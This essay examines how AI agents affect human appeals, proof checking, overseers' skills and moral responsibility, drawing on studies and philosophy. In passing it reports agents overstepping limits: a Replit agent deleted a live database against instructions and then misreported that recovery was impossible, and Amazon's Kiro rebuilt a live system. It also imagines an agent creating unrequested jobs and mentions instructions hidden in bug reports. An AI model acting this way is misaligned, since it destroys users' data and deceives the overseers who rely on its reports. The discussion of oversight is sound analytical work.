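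The system's better record shows that the lender chose a good system, but not that the system was right about the applicant's file. Reasons would let him correct a mistake, or change something and apply again. They would be of little use if they came from someone who couldn't act on his reply, so both parts of his request make sense.

However, neither part necessarily requires a human. A program could list the debts behind the refusal, accept proof that they belong to somebody else and approve the loan within a minute. For an error of fact, that might be better than waiting three weeks for an officer. The case for a person is stronger if the applicant accepts the facts but objects to the rule, for example because it treats years spent caring for a child as unemployment. A program can explain the lender's rule, but it has no authority to decide that the lender was wrong to adopt it. The applicant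 needs to reach the people who set the rule, or someone who can put his objection to them.

A defender of the system can reply that the lender also owes applicants accuracy and consistency. If the lender handed every decision back to its loan officers, another 50 reliable applicants in every 1,000 would be refused loans, and their complaint would be at least as serious as his. Officers with discretion might also be more generous to people who argue well, and so give different answers to two applicants with identical files.

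This is a convincing argument against having people decide every case, but a much weaker one against allowing appeals. If 20 of the 50 appealed and an officer correctly reversed half of those refusals, the number of wrong refusals would fall to 40. The officer might also approve some people who then failed to repay. Appeals favour applicants with the time and confidence to make them, and in this example 30 people never do. When an appeal shows that a rule is wrong, the lender can reduce that unfairness by changing the rule and having the system reconsider every file it affected, including those of people who never appealed.

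### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Checking whether a proof is valid is no longer a good reason to keep a person in a mathematics workflow, because a program can check a proof completely. Lean, the best-known proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three of the papers contained a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. Lean isn't infallible, as it has had a bug that affected its soundness.

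In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means. They therefore urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if AI writes the proofs. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, so the risk was that readers would assume it did.

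In the most careful examination so far, a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how the committee spent part of its time comparing the definitions in the Lean code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

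Machines could do much of this work. Once the committee had written its tests, a computer could check them, and an agent may eventually write better ones. But checking the code alone can't establish whether it matches what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory". An agent could study how physicists use the term and report a mismatch. If their usage turned out to be ambiguous, the physicists would have to decide what they wanted the theorem to establish.

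Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. People have no method that always works either, so this alone doesn't make them indispensable. The paper's examples matter more in practice. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Bastounis and colleagues argue that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't correspond to the prose proof. The mismatch doesn't invalidate the formal proof, but someone who studies the prose proof can't rely on Lean to confirm that it is correct.

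Credit was another matter that no proof checker could settle. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the Navier–Stokes result started a similar dispute, because two human scientists were already working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it. An agent could search for earlier papers and probably find more than a person would. But mathematicians decide by convention how much a new proof can borrow from earlier work before it has to credit that work, and they can change the convention.

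People also have to decide how to use AI's abilities. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that rushing to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage. The Yang–Mills committee withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, which some people thought was wrong. By late November its members were convinced that a short delay before release was valuable, but they released everything because they believed that such a policy "should not be set by the group that applies it" and that the physics community hadn't yet discussed it.

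## Whether people stay able to oversee work they no longer do

An engineer who can tell that an agent's database change is dangerous probably learned to do so by making database changes herself and breaking a few things. In the overnight pipeline, agents now make all the changes. Her knowledge may fade within five years, and a colleague who joins next month may never acquire it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual because the plant is behaving strangely. But skills fade without use, and someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice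 because people learn mainly by acting on a process and seeing what happens.

Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to monitor those decisions. The operator can't redo them in time, so can only judge whether they look acceptable.

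### Skill, situation awareness and attention

A highly skilled and alert overseer can still lack situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the environment. Bainbridge wrote of an operator's "working storage", a mental picture of what the process is doing and will probably do next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

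Suppose an alarm wakes the company's best database engineer at 3 a.m. She has 20 years of experience and is fully attentive, but the agents have deployed 200 changes since she went to bed. She doesn't know which of them affected the customer table, or that another agent has already started restoring a backup. She needs a good summary and time to read it, not more practice. A new graduate who had followed every change that night would know what had happened but not what to do about it. Attention can fail separately from skill and knowledge of the situation, as it did among the testers who had already answered dozens of prompts.

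A person can regain more awareness when a failure develops slowly. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

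### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They start from the premise that an overseer needs skill, situation awareness and critical judgement, which is hard to dispute. They then argue that handing work to agents gives people fewer chances to use these abilities, which therefore weaken. The evidence for this is mixed.

An overseer whose skills have weakened then approves work more readily and takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that people take these shortcuts, but they may do so because they are busy, not because they have lost any ability.

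The last step is a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If approvals from tired people count as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, and the loop repeats. There is evidence for some parts of the loop, including research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop only as a possibility.

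The loop also depends on developers using approvals without checking them. A developer could compare a sample of approvals with what happened afterwards and discard the careless ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting them. But relying on model feedback would also weaken this loop, because approvals from tired reviewers would have less influence.

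The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" slightly overstates the argument. People risk losing skill because they stop doing the work, so an overseer who still did some of it might keep her abilities. The two best-known studies of skill also tested people who worked with AI help, not people who supervised agents all day.

### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three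 months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined with the AI switched off.

If AI caused this six-percentage-point fall, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points, and there was still a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

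But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questions whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. They may have been more tired or changed their habits.

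Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Trials generally show that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which fits this explanation, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For less experienced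 doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which could be due to chance or to practice gained in the meantime. Given the margin of error, a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among the experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about skill but less so about oversight, because overseers keep working with AI, as the Polish doctors did. The Polish study is weak evidence that AI destroys expertise, but it is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring what doctors find without it.

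### Learning to code with AI

New engineers may be a greater concern than experienced ones, because they can't fall back on skills they never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI chatbot for help, including a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

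The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the available marks (Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17 percent), and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is one of the skills an overseer needs most. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical AI user only one, so the AI users had less practice at fixing errors.

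Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the chatbot. The four who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more curious.

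In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but doubts that they learn less overall. Someone who learns three quarters as much from each task but completes twice as many might learn more in total, though he doesn't know whether this happens in practice. He notes that Shen and Tamkin's participants had little reason to learn Trio and that the chatbot used an old model, GPT-4o. A newer model might have saved them more time, but Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because agents require even less of the user.

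A later experiment with an agent fits that prediction. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built a better game but understood their own code much less well. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, its users did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 people. Of those with AI help, 41 percent couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others.

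The evidence over longer periods is less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies covering 1,069 school and university students. In exams without AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Students on a course also have lectures and revision, which may make up for what they miss when AI does an exercise.

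People evidently learn less about a piece of work when they delegate it. It is still unknown whether years of delegation would leave a profession unable to supervise its machines. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring them. A company could therefore be relying on its older engineers' skills, as Bainbridge feared, while all its productivity figures looked good.

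### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, but they don't test them on people who oversee agents. One is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, which prevents anchoring and gives them practice in forming a judgement. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that measures that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. Such measures take time, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance. An engineer could record a view first for the six database changes a night, but not for all 600 changes.

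Planted errors, like the known-bad database change in the pipeline's weekly test, are mainly useful for showing when reviewers need a break, different work or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. One harmless planted fault a week among about 42 real database changes probably wouldn't reduce reviewers' trust, but it would do little to keep them alert.

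This kind of measurement is also surveillance. Employers could track how quickly staff approve things or how often they disagree with the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such data may end up in performance reviews. Reviewers might then leave a change open without reading it, so that they seem to have spent longer on it. Judging individuals by planted faults would also be unfair, because each person sees too few of them. If four reviewers share 52 planted faults a year, each sees 13, and someone who catches 60 percent on average has about a one in ten chance of catching five or fewer. The results are more useful for judging the review process as a whole.

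Rotating people between tasks mostly relieves fatigue, while rotating them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task is meant to preserve skill. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted people to use it to learn general strategies.

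The Polish study complicates the case for regular unaided work. Its doctors carried out 47 percent of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most companies would provide, yet detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it, and if something else did, the study doesn't show that AI causes a loss of skill for unaided work to prevent.

Practice may still help people who are learning. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores of the group without AI to the errors its members had to resolve themselves. This suggests that engineers should spend their unaided time diagnosing faults rather than typing routine code. One day of unaided work a fortnight would cost the company about $25,000 a year per engineer at $2 a minute, so it might reserve this practice for the few people it expects to handle emergencies.

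Separating the overseer from anyone who gains from approval removes a motive for saying yes. A simple example is GitHub's rule against people approving the output of their own automation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a rule keeps working even when the overseer's judgement has declined. But it doesn't restore that judgement, and an outsider may know less about the purpose of a change. An overseer paid per change reviewed would also have a reason to hurry.

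### Will people adapt, or tools improve?

People learned when to trust search engines, but they may find it harder to learn when to trust agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users look at a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent asks them to authorise a whole series of actions. Search engines also give users more feedback. A bad result is usually obvious within seconds, and after a few hundred searches people have a fair idea of what to expect. Someone overseeing an agent that rarely fails has few chances to learn when not to trust it, and may stop checking.

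Better tools are a more promising answer, particularly for situation awareness. A screen that showed the woken engineer which changes had touched the customer table could save her half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are part of the solution, but argue that people need skill to judge an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong. Balepur's experiment partly supports them, because the agent's users could see every proposed edit and a summary of the work but still understood their code less well. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing agents to help their users learn again. Such an agent might ask an engineer to predict what a change will do before showing her, but this only helps if she leaves the feature on.

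### Skills that people can afford to lose

Goedecke observes that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn about it. If agents can do a task reliably, preserving the human skill may waste money. Even Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick query, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less.

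This is plausible for tasks where a failure is obvious, stopping does little harm, and the failure can be fixed without the lost skill. Bainbridge made a similar exception, recommending automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and inexpensive. Formatting code, remembering commands, and checking each step of a proof that Lean can check all meet these conditions. Most repairs to the export button probably do too, because the pipeline can restore yesterday's version and customers can wait until an agent produces a better one.

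A company can't safely let its staff forget how to diagnose a corrupted customer database. Restoring yesterday's copy would lose today's orders, the agents may have caused the damage, and the company can't wait a year while somebody learns how databases fail. Finding adenomas is also a risky skill to lose as long as AI misses some, because a missed one may stay hidden for years. If the lender's staff forgot how to read bank statements, nothing would visibly break, but nobody there could tell whether an applicant was right when he said the debts in his file belonged to somebody else.

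## Who is responsible when a person only starts the process

A workflow may reject a loan application without anyone at the lender making that decision. Somebody set up the workflow, perhaps years ago, and it has handled every application since. The law determines whether the lender owes the applicant any money, but whether anyone is morally responsible for the rejection is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what "responsible" means.

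Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. In Matthias's version in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a person is responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between real alternatives. Ignorance doesn't always excuse her, because she may have had a duty to find out. For example, a driver should have his brakes checked, so he isn't excused if he doesn't know that they have worn out.

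### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose a waiter trips on a loose carpet and spills soup over a guest. If the manager knew about the carpet and ignored it, she is to blame, because she did something wrong and has no good excuse. If the carpet came loose only a minute earlier, perhaps nobody is to blame. The restaurant still owes the guest an explanation and should repair the harm by paying for the dry cleaning. The manager also has a duty to prevent such accidents, even if nobody ever trips.

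Blame depends mostly on control and knowledge. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that people can be accountable for harm they didn't directly cause, because of their position, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with liability, which is mostly about who must legally compensate whom.

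### From approving a fix to work that an agent starts

Suppose the overnight pipeline repairs the export button, but the exported file now sometimes lists a payment twice. A small wholesaler that pays its suppliers from this file overpays them by $40,000 and recovers only half. The following cases all involve this same fault and loss, and differ only in the part people play.

In the simplest case, an engineer approves the fix before it goes out. She has control, because the fix can't ship without her, but it is less clear that she could have known about the fault. If she had the code in front of her and enough time to read it, she should have seen the fault and is at least partly to blame. If she saw only a one-line summary, or had 600 changes to approve, her ignorance is partly the fault of whoever arranged her work. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) raises a similar problem about fighter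 pilots whose computers label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on what the computer shows.

Now suppose the engineer only starts the run. She reads the customer's complaint, tells the pipeline to deal with it and goes home. She has less control, because she decides whether the pipeline runs but not what it produces. She knows what the task is and that about one in a hundred of the pipeline's changes is faulty. However careful she is, she can't know about this fault, because the code doesn't exist yet when she starts the run.

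Alternatively, an engineer scheduled the pipeline a year ago to take up the oldest open complaint every night, and has since left the company. She can't log in, so she no longer has any control. Her knowledge is out of date because the agents and the code have changed, and the wholesaler became a customer after she left. Her successor could cancel the schedule in a moment but may not know it exists, in which case neither of them has both the knowledge and the control.

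If the complaint starts the run, nobody at the company chooses the task, and perhaps nobody knows that night that a run is happening. This is better than the abandoned schedule in one respect, because the engineer who connected the pipeline to the complaints inbox works at the company and can disconnect it. But she knew only in general terms that all sorts of complaints would arrive and that the pipeline would handle some of them badly. The customer who set off this particular run, possibly the wholesaler, wanted a working file.

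Finally, an agent may create the trigger. While tidying the code, it notices that exports are slow and sets up a weekly job to make them faster. One of the job's changes causes the double payments. No person chose the task, the timing or the rule. Staff could switch the job off, but only if they know it exists. The last relevant human decision was to let agents create jobs.

The wholesaler loses $20,000 in every case, but blame is harder to assign when a person only starts the process. The case for compensating the wholesaler hardly changes, because the company chose to run the pipeline, earns money from it and could have spent some of that money on better tests. The duty to prevent harm probably becomes more important, because if nobody looks at individual runs, more depends on how carefully somebody set them up.

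The company also owes an explanation, and it can't simply pass on the agent's own account. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe a 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database despite explicit instructions to leave it alone. The agent then told the user that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did. Medsker and Virmani therefore want companies to record an agent's commands as it runs them, since an explanation written afterwards may be false.

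Hron (2026) writes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* that a lawyer remains responsible for what an AI system does on her behalf. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells technology to law firms. The claim is plausible if responsibility means the duty to answer to her client, which she has because she is his lawyer. It is less plausible that she is to blame for a mistake she could not have foreseen or prevented.

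### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The argument runs as follows.

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something over which they didn't have enough control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it doesn't, responsibility falls on the manufacturer.
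3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

Under the traditional rule, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines a learning lift that doesn't fit this rule. It adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

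Matthias also considers adding a human expert to check the machine's decisions. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. Similarly, a company that had enough people to do 100 hours of careful review a day would have less reason to run the overnight pipeline.

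Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He rules out blaming its programmers, who couldn't predict this choice and may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. He also rules out blaming the commanding officer, who sent the aircraft into battle but didn't choose the target. He rules out blaming the aircraft too, because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but aren't mature enough to answer for what they do.

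Sparrow then adds the premise that in war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the people killed, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law have to deal with the gap.

Sparrow's extra premise is much less plausible for an export button. Most people accept that software can go wrong without anyone being to blame, and Sparrow himself accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. The lender's case is harder, because a wrongly refused applicant can reasonably insist that somebody answer for the refusal. But a person can owe the applicant an explanation and a correction without being to blame.

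The step from unpredictable actions to insufficient control is the weakest part of Matthias's argument. The company can't predict which of tomorrow's 600 changes will be faulty, but it knows to expect about six. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but responsibility doesn't normally require a guarantee. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is responsible for the injuries, even without knowing whom the bricks will hit. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) similarly points out that a person who tosses a coin to settle an important matter can't blame the coin for the result.

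A company that knows the fault rate is responsible for accepting it. Whether it is to blame depends on how reasonable that decision was, and a rate that is fine for the colour of a button may be reckless for payment records. Companies can also use a known rate as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can call every mistake expected, even though somebody decided that 94 percent was good enough.

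*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. This follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But one party can answer for what another does, as parents do when their toddler breaks a window. A computer's lack of accountability is a good reason to make sure that a person or company answers for its decisions, but not a sufficient reason to forbid all such decisions.

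### Gaps that have nothing to do with blame

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which can also occur with systems that don't learn.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in the double payments has a good excuse |
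| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The engineer can't tell a colleague why the export code changed |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public housing agency uses the lender's system and can't explain a refusal |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody thinks that checking the agents' new jobs is part of their own work |

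Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. The company might learn from a full record of the run how the double payments happened, and still find that nobody could have foreseen them. Compensation might satisfy the wholesaler without making the next harm less likely, particularly if the company can easily afford to pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against relying only on more transparent AI or on new liability rules.

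When agents create their own triggers, the gap in active responsibility is probably the most urgent one, because a company can close it before anything goes wrong. To do so, the company needs someone who knows what the agents may start and has the time and authority to stop it.

### Many hands

Sometimes several people are to blame for a harm, but nobody can tell who they are. Cooper and colleagues revisit this "problem of many hands", which Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. One person rarely makes all of a company's decisions about a program. Different groups of engineers write its parts, which rely on software from elsewhere, and the hardware may fail as well. The people who contributed most directly to the harm may not have made the important decisions.

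Suppose the engineer who wrote the export tests forgot about repeated payments, another engineer labelled export changes as low-risk, and a manager ignored a complaint about a similar fault in March. Any one of them could have prevented the wholesaler's loss by doing their job properly, and each can truthfully say that either of the others could have prevented it too.

The many-hands case differs from the gap that Matthias describes. A log can help a great deal with many hands, because an investigator with a complete record would find three people who could and should have acted differently. It can help much less with a true responsibility gap, where she would find that everyone had done what others could reasonably ask of them, so more information wouldn't identify anyone to blame.

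In practice the two overlap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat many hands as an older source of the culpability gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Knowledge and control are worth separating because they call for different remedies. The successor who inherits the schedule needs to learn that it exists, whereas an engineer who knows about a dangerous job but lacks permission to stop it needs that permission.

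*AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (Giessler, 2026) applies the same worry to AI agents. It summarises the philosopher Luciano Floridi's argument about "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone involved is partly responsible for the harm an agent causes, but nobody is responsible enough. The user wanted the result but not the harm. The company that deployed the agent configured it but didn't choose the particular action, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour.

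This describes the double payments quite well, but it can suggest that each person's blame shrinks as more people are involved. If five people deliberately push a stranger's car off a cliff, each of them is fully to blame. In the pipeline, each person is only slightly to blame because each made only a slight mistake, and the same would be true if only one person had made a mistake. Someone who makes a slight mistake can still have a duty to explain what she did and help prevent a repeat.

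### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

A driver who hits someone may be too drunk to control the car or understand the danger, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Philosophers call this idea tracing, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to systems with several people and machines. If nobody had enough control and understanding to be responsible when the harm happened, somebody may have had them when the company designed, bought or switched on the system.

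If the complaint starts the run, tracing leads back to the engineer who connected the pipeline to the inbox. Suppose she knew that customers paid suppliers from exported files but didn't bother to test payments. She is then to blame in much the same way as the drunk driver, even if she was asleep when the fault shipped. If she tested payments thoroughly and no reasonable test would have caught the fault, tracing still leads to her, but not to anything she did wrong. Deploying a well-tested pipeline is usually reasonable, unlike drinking before driving.

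Tracing therefore gives investigators an earlier place to look, but they may still find no one to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this but deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Their argument is convincing about blame, but it doesn't settle whether the wholesaler gets an explanation or its money back.

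Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that responsibility can shift if somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea. Similarly, an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report, and an agent in the pipeline could follow them. Most of the blame would then belong to the attacker, although the company may share it if it knew about such attacks and took no precautions.

When an agent starts a job itself, the chain is longer and leads back to whoever allowed agents to create jobs. That person probably couldn't foresee double payments, but she could foresee that agents would sometimes start unwanted work. She therefore had a duty to limit and check such jobs, and she is to blame if she neglected it. If she took sensible precautions, she may have nothing to apologise for beyond the loss itself.

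Medsker and Virmani argue that an AI system's apparent decisions always come from objectives, permissions and limits that people chose. This is a useful guide for an investigation, but contributing to a harm isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. They report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect and instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani point out that Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had never extended that rule to agents. An investigation that stopped at the engineer would miss whoever was in charge of the rule.

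Tracing can also lead to someone who later took over the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who has a duty to check, before flying, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. He can rely on mechanics and inspectors for much of this. An engineer who takes over the pipeline also has a duty to find out which schedules are running, so she can't plead ignorance forever. She can check for jobs that agents create only if the pipeline lists them, and its designers have a duty to make this possible.

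### Control without approving each action

So far control has meant the power to start or stop something. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a different account, called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The second is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can and can't do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

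A system tracks the right thing only if its behaviour would change when that thing changed. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The company could apply this test to the pipeline. Suppose support staff learn that customers pay suppliers from exported files and record this where the agents can read it. If the pipeline then tests export changes more strictly, it is responding to a human reason, even though nobody approves its runs. If it carries on as before because the old tests still pass, it has the same defect as the wolf classifier.

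One could object that a system can match the engineer's reasons without being under her control, just as a stranger who happens to share her values may do everything she would want without her controlling him. Tracking partly avoids this problem because it requires the pipeline's behaviour to change if her reasons change, whereas the stranger would carry on as before. It is harder to say whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open and accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. The lender's system might respond perfectly to the lender's wish to avoid risk and hardly at all to an applicant's reasons for a gap in employment.

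A run started by a complaint can meet both conditions of meaningful human control if the pipeline responds to what people care about and the engineer who connected it understands its weaknesses and accepts her role. The pipeline may still occasionally double a payment, because meaningful human control requires reasonable reliability, not perfection. Meeting the conditions therefore helps to identify who should answer for the pipeline, but it doesn't show that the engineer is to blame for a particular fault.

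The agent's weekly job does worse because, although it may respond to a real human preference for fast exports, nobody can understand its limits without knowing it exists. Someone who understood what kinds of jobs agents create and regularly checked them might still meet the second condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more doubtful about systems that can reprogram themselves, because people may be unable to show that such systems still respond to the right reasons. Agents that can rewrite their own triggers and tests are close to that description.

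### Does the gap exist, and would it matter?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers on the responsibility gap into those who doubt it exists, those who accept it without much concern, and those who consider it a serious problem. Tigard, who is in the first group, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of technological entities.

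The idea works fairly well if a complaint starts the run. The wholesaler protests, an engineer explains what happened, and the company returns the money and adds a test for repeated payments. People have dealt with the harm responsibly even though nobody controlled that night's run. They could respond to the agent's weekly job similarly, by correcting the agent and withdrawing its permission to create jobs.

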